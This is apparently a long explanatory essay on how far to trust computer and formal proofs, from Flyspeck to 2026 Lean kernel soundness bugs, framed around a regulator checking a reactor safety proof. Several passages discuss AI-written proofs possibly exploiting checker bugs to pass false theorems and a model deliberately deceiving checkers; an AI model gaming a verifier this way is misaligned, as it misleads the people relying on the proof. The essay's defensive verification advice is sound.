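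The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* also changed their policy. Until then, Thomas reports, teams of referees had checked computer proofs thoroughly. According to the journal's *Editorial Board* page, it considers computer-assisted proofs only of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Instead they look at how the authors guarded against error. The editors suggest interval arithmetic to control rounding errors, readable code and consistency checks to guard against programming mistakes, and repeated calculations to guard against computer faults. Authors must also supply the code, documentation and output, which the journal keeps online.

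This is a reasonable way to decide what to print, since later mathematicians can read the code and object. But it means that a computer proof can appear in the leading journal of mathematics before any outsider has read all of its code. The editors define readable code as code that an interested person can "readily check", and it would have been hard to argue that the Kepler programs met this definition.

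The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) recommend that independent researchers should be able to examine all the relevant calculations. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) adds that authors must make their code available, with proper comments. Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* now hold human authors fully responsible for a paper's correctness, including any proof that an AI tool contributed. None of these documents requires a formal proof.

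### Flyspeck

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to formalise the whole proof, partly to bypass the referees. He called it Flyspeck, a word built around the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the work. The project finished on 10 August 2014, after roughly 20 years of labour in total and half a million lines of code. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017), the official account, divides the proof into four parts.

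| Part | What it establishes | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | The conjecture follows from the three calculations below | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| List of graphs | A list of 18,762 graphs includes every possible counterexample | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Linear programs | None of the graphs on the list gives a real counterexample (43,078 cases) | HOL Light | About 15 hours |
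| Inequalities | Nearly a thousand inequalities hold, after division into more than 23,000 pieces | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor hours |

The team kept the formal statement short so that people could check it. For every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains the centres of at most

$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

balls of radius 1. Dividing the number of balls by *r*³ gives approximately the density, and the limit becomes π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The second term allows for balls that stick out at the edge of the sphere, and it shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. The team deliberately avoided the notion of volume, which would have added more definitions for a reader to check.

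The inequalities took so long because HOL Light derived every addition and multiplication from the rules of logic instead of using the processor's built-in arithmetic, which can round wrongly if the software or the chip has a fault. The team ran the calculation on 32 processor cores for less than a week, and Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated it that autumn with identical results.

The linear programs were much quicker, because a fast program that nobody had to trust did the hard part. A linear program here is a set of simple inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy, and the aim is to show that no numbers satisfy them all. For example, suppose that

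$$x - 1.42y \le 3.15, \qquad x + y \le 6, \qquad x \ge 5.$$

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the *y* terms and leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67. So *x* is less than 4.83, which contradicts *x* ≥ 5. Finding the right multipliers can be difficult when there are hundreds of inequalities, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If the untrusted program supplies bad multipliers, the contradiction does not appear and HOL Light does not produce a theorem.

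### What Flyspeck still trusted

Flyspeck relied not only on its two proof assistants but also on the transfer of results between systems and computers. The team proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs was complete, but needed the result in HOL Light. Hales translated the statement by hand, and HOL Light accepted the translation without proof. In the official account, Hales and colleagues call this their greatest vulnerability to error, though they note that the translation involved no mathematical reasoning. They also used a modified version of HOL Light to collect the inequalities, which different computers had proved separately. It accepted a theorem from another computer if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and all its definitions matched.

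In 2022 Hales called the translated statement "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Colleagues had made progress towards proving it in HOL Light but had not finished. He also criticised the team for verifying code that its author had not written with verification in mind, which broke what he considers a cardinal rule. The method for generating graphs came from a program he had written around 1993. By the time he had to prove the method correct, it had gone from Java to ML, then to Isabelle and then to HOL Light. In hindsight, he would have started from a different method.

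### Where the errors were

The most serious error in Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture was in the written argument. To simplify a cluster, Hales slid groups of balls around as rigid pieces, without considering that a moving group might bump into another ball before the move was complete. Such a collision is impossible, but proving this takes about 13 pages in the 2009 revision. The team, not a proof assistant's kernel, found the gap while writing a more detailed version of the proof for people to formalise.

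The team also corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs, in code that used symmetry to save time. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty lines, so its list was complete. But when the team adapted the program for a new version of the proof, the bug made it miss two graphs in an early draft. A regulator should remember this when a supplier wants to reuse a program that worked at another plant.

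For both theorems, people worried most about the calculations, but the worst errors turned up in arguments that people had written and checked. This is some evidence that careful programmers can be trusted with a well-defined calculation, but not strong evidence, because the formal checks covered only some of the original Kepler calculations. Hales and colleagues reported in 2009 that a formal proof had confirmed the 1998 list of graphs. But the team never formally checked the full set of original inequalities, and by 2014 it had replaced all of them and much of the geometry. Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* claims that the formal proof "completely resolves the question of whether the proof is valid". That is true of the new proof, but Hales and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code.

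A formal proof of the four colour theorem came 29 years after Appel and Haken's proof, and one of the Kepler conjecture came 16 years after Hales and Ferguson's. Most mathematicians had believed both claims before there was any proof, because nobody had found a map that needed five colours or a denser way to stack oranges. For someone who already believed the Kepler conjecture, Flyspeck, the project that formally proved it, removed only a small remaining doubt, but it also repaired a gap in the earlier proof and produced a clearer one.

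The formal proof did more for people who had no opinion of Hales or his referees, because they could now read a short statement and run the check on their own computers without relying on anyone's reputation. Hales said in 2014 that the referees' opinion about correctness "no longer matters". This is nearly true, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the Kepler conjecture and that the separate parts fit together.

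The reactor official is in the same position as those outsiders, and she needs more confidence than the referees could offer. Confidence of 99 per cent is enough for the Kepler conjecture but would be too little for a whole industry. If regulators licensed a hundred plants on proofs that each deserved 99 per cent confidence, they should expect about one of the proofs to be wrong.

### The reactor's 40 million boxes

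The official can learn a lot about the supplier's program without reading it. She should ask whether it used interval arithmetic on each box or only tested the middle. If it only tested the middle, some state near a corner might lead out of the safe set, so 40 million passes would not be a proof. She should also ask who showed that the boxes cover the whole safe set and that passing the test implies what the theorem needs. People wrote that part of the argument, and the history of both theorems suggests looking there for mistakes. The safe set is probably defined twice, once in C++ and once in Lean, so someone needs to check that the two definitions agree.

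If another team wrote a second program, comparing the two programs' results would expose many coding mistakes, but not a mistake in a description that both teams had followed. The second team should therefore start from the equations for the plant, not from the first team's notes.

Time is probably a weak objection to formalising the calculation, though the supplier may raise it. If Lean needed a tenth of a second for each box, 40 million boxes would take about 1,100 processor hours, or a day and a half on a computer with 32 cores. That is less than a quarter of the processor time that the Kepler inequalities needed. Formalisation also takes much less human work than it did for Flyspeck, now that AI agents have formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days.

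Hales's experience suggests that the engineers should not try to verify their existing C++ program. They can still use it, without trusting it, to work out where to split the boxes and record the splits in a file. They can then write a short new program in Lean, prove it correct there, and use it to confirm that the recorded boxes cover the safe set and that each one passes. All this could fit into the official's three months, and it would remove the assumption about the boxes from the axiom list.

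## Examining the proof checker and the software beneath it

Suppose the supplier has now formalised both the box calculation and the theorem about heat. The reactor proof no longer depends on a C++ program or a journal article, and Lean accepts it. The official still has to decide how far to trust Lean's acceptance. Lean could accept a false theorem because of a bad axiom, a bug in the kernel, a fault in the compiler or the runtime, a compromised operating system or a hardware error.

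### What an axiom list shows

Most Lean proofs of ordinary mathematics depend on no more than three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: a proof may pick a member of any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: when a proof groups related objects together, it may treat them as equal, like the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

Even a very large proof can depend on only a few axioms. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with the company's AI system, Claude, and released on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

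The supplier should have to explain anything else on the reactor proof's axiom list. One possible entry comes from `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a proof nobody has written. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal. Lean gives only a warning when a file contains `sorry`, but the axiom list shows it.

Another possible entry is an axiom that records the result of a long calculation. Lean can run the calculation as ordinary compiled code, which is much faster than checking every step in the kernel. An engineer with 40 million boxes to check would be tempted to do this. The proof would then depend on the compiler working correctly for every box, and the official should know that before she accepts it.

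An axiom list does not expose every trick in a Lean proof. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The axiom list exposed two of the tricks. Three others changed a definition and passed every automatic check, so only a person who read the definitions would notice. One more skipped the kernel and was caught only when a kernel checked the file again.

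Another, more theoretical worry is that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction. Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", while most mathematicians learn set theory. Both arose in response to a paradox Bertrand Russell found in 1901 about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reassures mathematicians that they can translate arguments from either system into the other if they add some assumptions about very large infinite sets.

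*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) states that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. A contradiction here would matter far more than a bad reactor permit, but set theorists have studied these cardinals for about a century without finding one, so the official can reasonably spend no time on this risk.

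### Why the kernel matters most

The rest of a proof assistant does not have to be reliable if the kernel is sound, which means that

$$\text{for every file } \pi:\quad \text{if the kernel accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } S, \text{ then } S \text{ follows from the axioms.}$$

The condition is the same whether the file came from a careful mathematician, a buggy search program or a dishonest supplier.

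Lean's kernel has to check every file correctly. In everyday use, it receives only files produced by Lean's other tools, which catch many errors first. A kernel could check millions of such files correctly and still accept a false theorem in a file those tools would never produce. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weaker evidence than they seem when a proof comes from an unfamiliar source.

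For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. As a precaution, it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Still, the reactor proof should get the stricter checks because an AI system wrote most of it.

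A single soundness bug can be enough to prove anything at all. Suppose a faulty kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, and let *p* be the pressure in the vessel. Multiplying both sides by *p* gives

$$0 \cdot p = 1 \cdot p, \quad\text{so}\quad 0 = p.$$

The pressure is therefore always zero, and it never exceeds 80 bar.

### The Collatz "disproof" and other bugs of 2026

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search proof checkers for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of false statements in Rocq, two in nanoda, and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda is an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

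Lean's clean result did not last. Patrick Hulin discovered a soundness bug with the help of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a correction on 22 July, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean and nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof of the conjecture. Jonathan Brossard's security notice, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), reports that the axiom list was empty.

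On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in Lean's kernel and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, as Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (1 August 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected version to 28 July.

The bug was a missing check in the code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways its values can be built. For example, the whole numbers are built by starting from zero and repeatedly adding one. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, such as a folder type defined using a list of folders. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the code and that the logic itself was sound.

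Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but an unrelated bug meant it lacked a different check. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof got past a week-old copy of nanoda because it exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because AI models had become good enough to find them.

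The developers fixed the bug in an hour, but it had affected every earlier version of Lean 4, so a permit granted that June would have relied on a proof checked by a faulty kernel. The bug would not have made the reactor proof wrong, but the regulator would have needed to recheck the proof with the corrected kernel, as Brossard recommends for any security-critical proof.

More bugs followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and a possible sixth. On 24 August, De Moura published a second postmortem, about the hunt for soundness bugs in the kernel. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more soundness bugs that developers had found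 with AI and fixed.

Most of these bugs could not have fooled someone who followed the recommended procedure, which uses a tool called comparator. The user gives comparator the theorem's statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the proof is of exactly that statement and has a kernel check the proof. Only two of the five bugs in the August list could get past comparator, and only if it relied on Lean's official kernel alone. Nanoda caught every bug that Selsam's search found.

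The 2026 record gives the official two reasons to be cautious about a claim that nobody has found a bug in a checker. First, the value of an unsuccessful search depends on who searched, and Stérin's search was out of date within four months. Second, developers can fix only the bugs they know about. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz case that "This is going to keep happening."

### Does Lean's kernel do too much?

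Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design made such trouble more likely. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days after the fix, he argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. Systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light start with a few simple principles and build everything more complicated, including inductive types, from them outside the kernel. A mistake in that outside code may stop a proof from working, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, so a mistake in how it does so can make it accept a false theorem.

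Paulson cites Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil", though he admits that the toil is tedious. He says his own system, Isabelle, has had a few bugs, more than HOL Light but far fewer than "certain other systems".

Paulson also objects to Lean's practice of storing a complete record of each theorem's proof, called a proof term, which the kernel and other programs can check. Isabelle and HOL Light follow an older design, in which the programming language ensures that other parts of the program can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. Each function applies one rule of logic, so there is no need to keep a record. Paulson likens proof terms to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare won't start either. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error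 that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, two days later, defends proof terms without mentioning Paulson. An attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory, so the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof in isolation from the software that produced it. De Moura calls this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms. In a post that March, he had also described a 2022 case in which an independent checker did catch a kernel error.

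Paulson seems right about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers have partly moved toward his view. De Moura reported in October that Arthur Adjedj was renovating the kernel and working on simpler ones. Breitner has written a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, which is much like the work Paulson recommends. But proof terms are valuable to a regulator because, with a complete record, she can have the reactor proof checked by a program independent of the supplier, and check it again after the next bug. She could still keep that record with a smaller kernel.

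### Compilers and Thompson's argument

A kernel with perfect source code could still give wrong results if the compiler mistranslated that code into machine code, or if the runtime had a fault like the one beneath lean-zip.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a fault, which the security company Trail of Bits found in September. Lean 4.33.1 marked a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue check marks that normally mean a theorem is proved. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to that one. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version, but the case for that proof does not depend on the faulty function, because nanoda, which is written in Rust, also accepted the exported proof.

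Compilers can also contain deliberate faults. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an example in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He imagined changing a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so he imagined a second one, which would make the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. Every new compiler would still add the secret password, but nothing in the source code of the compiler or the password program would reveal it.

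The same trick could work against a proof checker. A rigged compiler could recognise a kernel's source code and produce a program that accepts one particular false theorem. Neither reading the source code nor proving it correct would expose the tampering. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, which would rule out practically all software.

David A. Wheeler later developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler *A*, and write *C*(*s*) for the program that a compiler *C* produces from *s*. The tester takes an unrelated compiler *T* and makes

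$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s).$$

*X* is the suspect compiler as built by *T*. Its machine code will differ from *A*'s because *T* and *A* translate differently, but if both translate correctly, *X* should behave the same way as *A*. *Y* should then be bit-for-bit identical to *A*(*s*). If *A* adds hidden code when it compiles itself and *T* does not, *Y* and *A*(*s*) will differ.

This works only if *T* does not contain the same trick and a compiler always produces the same output from the same source. It also shows only that the machine code matches the source, which may have ordinary bugs. But an attacker would now have to rig two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. Another approach is to prove the compiler correct. Candle, a version of HOL Light that Paulson recommends as the "ultimate" for soundness, comes with a proof of its own soundness and uses a compiler that has also been proved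 correct.

For the reactor, a Thompson-style attack is much less likely than an accidental bug or a badly chosen assumption, because someone would have to plant it in a widely used compiler and aim it at proof checkers. The official can reduce the risk further with little effort by using checkers built with different compilers.

### The operating system and the hardware

The operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory. This matters in Lean because a proof file can contain small programs that run while Lean builds the proof. If Lean's kernel runs in the same process as these programs, a malicious one can interfere with it directly. Hulin's bug worked only in this situation, where an attacker could already use what Lean's developers call "blunter" methods.

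The remedy is to export the finished proof to a file and have a separate program check it. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a command, `lake check`, that does this inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. A sandbox also protects whoever checks the proof. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because, as he writes on Xena, AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

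None of this helps if the operating system has been compromised, since it could display "accepted" whatever the checker found. The supplier controls its own computers, so the regulator should run the check on her own.

Hardware faults can also cause errors. In 1994 Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. This flaw probably would not have affected a kernel, which mostly compares symbols and works with whole numbers. Memory chips also occasionally flip a bit at random, but such an error is much more likely to crash the checker or make it reject a good proof than to make it accept a bad one. Repeating the check on a computer with a different make of processor removes most of the risk from both faults.

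### Checkers that come with a proof

After the July bugs, Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working for years on one called lean4lean, but its proof was unfinished and did not yet cover inductive types. Lean4lean's code for inductive types followed the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to prove that part correct.

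On 30 July Breitner began work on a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Lean's library, Mathlib, but was too slow to be practical. He then supervised Claude as it wrote a different checker, con-leche, in Lean, along with a single proof that covers everything the checker could accept. De Moura announced con-leche on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

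The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Write [*S*] for the set that stands for a statement *S*, and [*e*] for the object that stands for a proof *e*. A false statement corresponds to the empty set. The aim is to show that

$$\text{if con-leche accepts } e \text{ as a proof of } S, \text{ then } [e] \in [S].$$

The empty set has no members, so *S* cannot be false. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm like the one behind the Collatz disproof, including undiscovered ones. This guarantee does not slow the checker. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, and uses fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

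The proof is about con-leche's source code, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program accept a false theorem. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so de Moura recommends checking a proof with both con-leche and con-ron.

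| | con-leche | con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| What its proof rules out | Mistakes in the algorithm that would let it accept a false theorem | Mistakes in the Rust translation that would make it depart from con-leche's algorithm |
| What else has to be right | The set theory is consistent, and Lean's compiler and runtime work | Con-leche's own proof is correct, Aeneas represents the Rust code faithfully, and Rust's compiler works |
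| Where the argument is circular | Lean's official kernel checked the proof | The proof is also in Lean |

Trusting con-leche involves circular reasoning. People want it because Lean's official kernel might have bugs, but they trust it because of a proof that the same kernel accepted. If that proof relied on a kernel bug, con-leche might have bugs too. Checking the proof with con-leche would not settle the matter, since a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof about itself.

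Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of logic that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof has to assume that a system of set theory is consistent. But Gödel's theorem does not require anyone to rely on one particular kernel, and other checkers, such as nanoda, can also check con-leche's proof.

The circle is also less dangerous than it sounds. It could lead con-leche to approve a false reactor theorem only if the official kernel had accepted a bad proof about con-leche, con-leche had a soundness bug, and the reactor proof exploited that bug. All three are very unlikely to happen together by accident. Deliberate deception is harder to dismiss, because AI systems wrote both con-leche's proof and most of the reactor proof. It would be worth asking whether the same model wrote both.

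The day after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers in different programming languages had all accepted it. Nanoda checked all 17 million lines in less than half an hour. A few more checks of a supplier's much shorter proof are therefore unlikely to take too long, although the reactor's 40 million boxes will add more computing time than one would expect from the number of lines.

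### What to ask whoever ran the check

The official does not need to understand nested inductive types to find out whether someone checked the reactor proof properly. She can ask the supplier's engineer, or whoever else ran the check, the following questions.

- **Which checkers did you use, and which versions?** "Lean" is not a full answer. The public record of the Collatz bug, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected, as well as a test version of 4.33.0. An old copy of nanoda would also be a bad sign.
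- **Did you export the proof and check it in a separate program?** If the engineer only saw check marks on the screen while working on the proof, the answer is no. For an AI-written proof, the engineer should have used comparator or something equally strict.
- **Where did the statement come from?** The checkers should have compared the proof with the statement that the official's own expert approved, not with a copy from the supplier's proof file.
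- **What is on the axiom list?** She should see the list itself. If it contains anything beyond the three standard axioms, she needs an explanation in plain English.
- **Did any checker reject the proof, crash or fail to finish?** Running out of memory is not the same as accepting a proof. De Moura asks users to tell Lean's developers if checkers disagree, and the official should hear about it too.
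- **Who compiled the checkers, and whose computers ran them?** At least one run should be on the regulator's computers, with a checker that does not depend on Lean's compiler, such as nanoda or con-ron.
- **What will you do when someone finds the next soundness bug?** The supplier should keep the exported proof and agree to have it checked again within a set number of days. The company should also decide now how it will run the reactor if the corrected checker rejects the proof.

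## Having the check repeated by others

Even if the supplier's engineer answers all seven questions well, the official is mostly relying on the engineer's word. She can reduce that reliance by having other people repeat the check. The most thorough example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the day after its release in November 2026.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

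Levent Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so no journal could have refereed the proof. Instead, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered, in order, the four questions about Lean proofs that Kevin Buzzard had published on Xena eight days earlier.

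Buzzard begins by asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. Mathlib states the hypothesis in a single line. It means that for every complex number *s*,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne -2, -4, -6, \dots \quad\text{and}\quad s \ne 1, \quad\text{then the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac12.$$

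Experts had gone over this line years before Alpöge's proof existed. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction gives ζ an arbitrary value at that point. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first version left the condition out, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the omission did no harm.

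The release also contains three theorems about relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions. Their statements came with the release, so nobody had vetted them in advance, and the communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny when whoever wrote the proof also chose the statement. This argument applies to the reactor theorem, because the supplier wrote both its statement and its proof.

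Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, that is, whether Lean can process every file without an error. Sutherland, at MIT, had compiled all the files by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University did so after him. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records another successful compilation, on servers at the University of Waterloo. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

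Code that compiles may still prove a different statement from the one claimed. An author could name a theorem `riemannHypothesis` and change a definition it depends on, so Buzzard also asks whether the code proves the statement that people agreed on. Members of the community wrote a separate file, called the challenge, which contains that statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the one in the challenge. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he had used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

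Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Sutherland ran several checkers and published a log, which by 22:05 UTC on the first day contained these results:

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 at about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
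| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted at 21:19, after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 at about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Export | Declined to give a verdict |
| Lean's official kernel | Export | Still running |

The log is more convincing because Sutherland included what went wrong. Lean4lean at first did not finish checking five files because they exceeded its step limit, and it accepted them when he raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one of the types in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. When the communities published their certificate at 13:55 UTC the next day, they listed con-ron and the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export.

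On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it within five hours.

### What other people need

Anyone could check Alpöge's files without his permission because they were public. The statement was already in Mathlib, so checkers did not have to negotiate what would count as a successful proof. The export also made checking safer and easier, because a checker reads it as data and never runs it as a program. Comparator therefore checks the export outside the sandbox where it built the proof, according to Lean's reference manual.

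Sutherland put the export online as a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. He also published its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that people can confirm they are all checking the same proof. Anyone who starts from the export can skip the compilation, but checking it with con-leche requires a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. A regulator can easily afford one, though it would be expensive for a household.

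Compilation had been an obstacle two months earlier, when Anthropic released its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13 million lines in 11 days. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparator matched its statement to Mathlib's. Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, tried to compile the code and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company temporarily gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

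The code compiled there, and Buzzard ran the standard checking tool. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for cheating by having an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent listed about 100 lines. Buzzard inspected them and found that they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs.

Anthropic had a stake in the result, so using the borrowed machine was a weakness in the check. There is no reason to think the company interfered. The code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Buzzard's work. The reactor proof is far shorter than either of these, and the official could check its 40 million boxes by renting enough computing power for a few days.

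The official will find it harder to recruit checkers. Dozens of volunteers checked the Riemann proof because the problem was famous. Fukui doubts we can assume they would have done the same for an unknown author, and nobody is likely to volunteer to check a proof about a chemical reactor. The official will probably have to pay two outside groups. She should give each of them the export and the approved statement, and ask for logs as candid as Sutherland's.

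### When two checks are really one

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran nanoda on the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's run made it less likely that a memory fault or a setup mistake had caused Sutherland's result. But if a bug in nanoda let it wrongly accept the proof, both runs would have given the same wrong answer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more checks fail for the same reason.

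The Riemann checks were not fully independent. Con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm, and lean4lean follows the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, where Alpöge works. Several checkers read the same export, so a fault in the exporting program could have made all their results wrong. These overlaps are less worrying because the official kernel and lean4lean also checked the compiled files without using the export, and anyone can repeat the published steps without Claude. However, every check used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and running more checkers would not reveal a mistake in it.

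Software engineers have studied common-cause failures since the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from the same specification and the system acts on the majority answer. A weaker form compares the results of just two programs. Swedish State Railways used such a pair around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever their results differed.

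The method works best if programs written separately also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor based on simulated radar echoes. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

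Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. At their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Nobody had copied, and the specification was clear on these points, but people still made the same mistakes in the same difficult places. Drawing programmers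 from two universities did not prevent this, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

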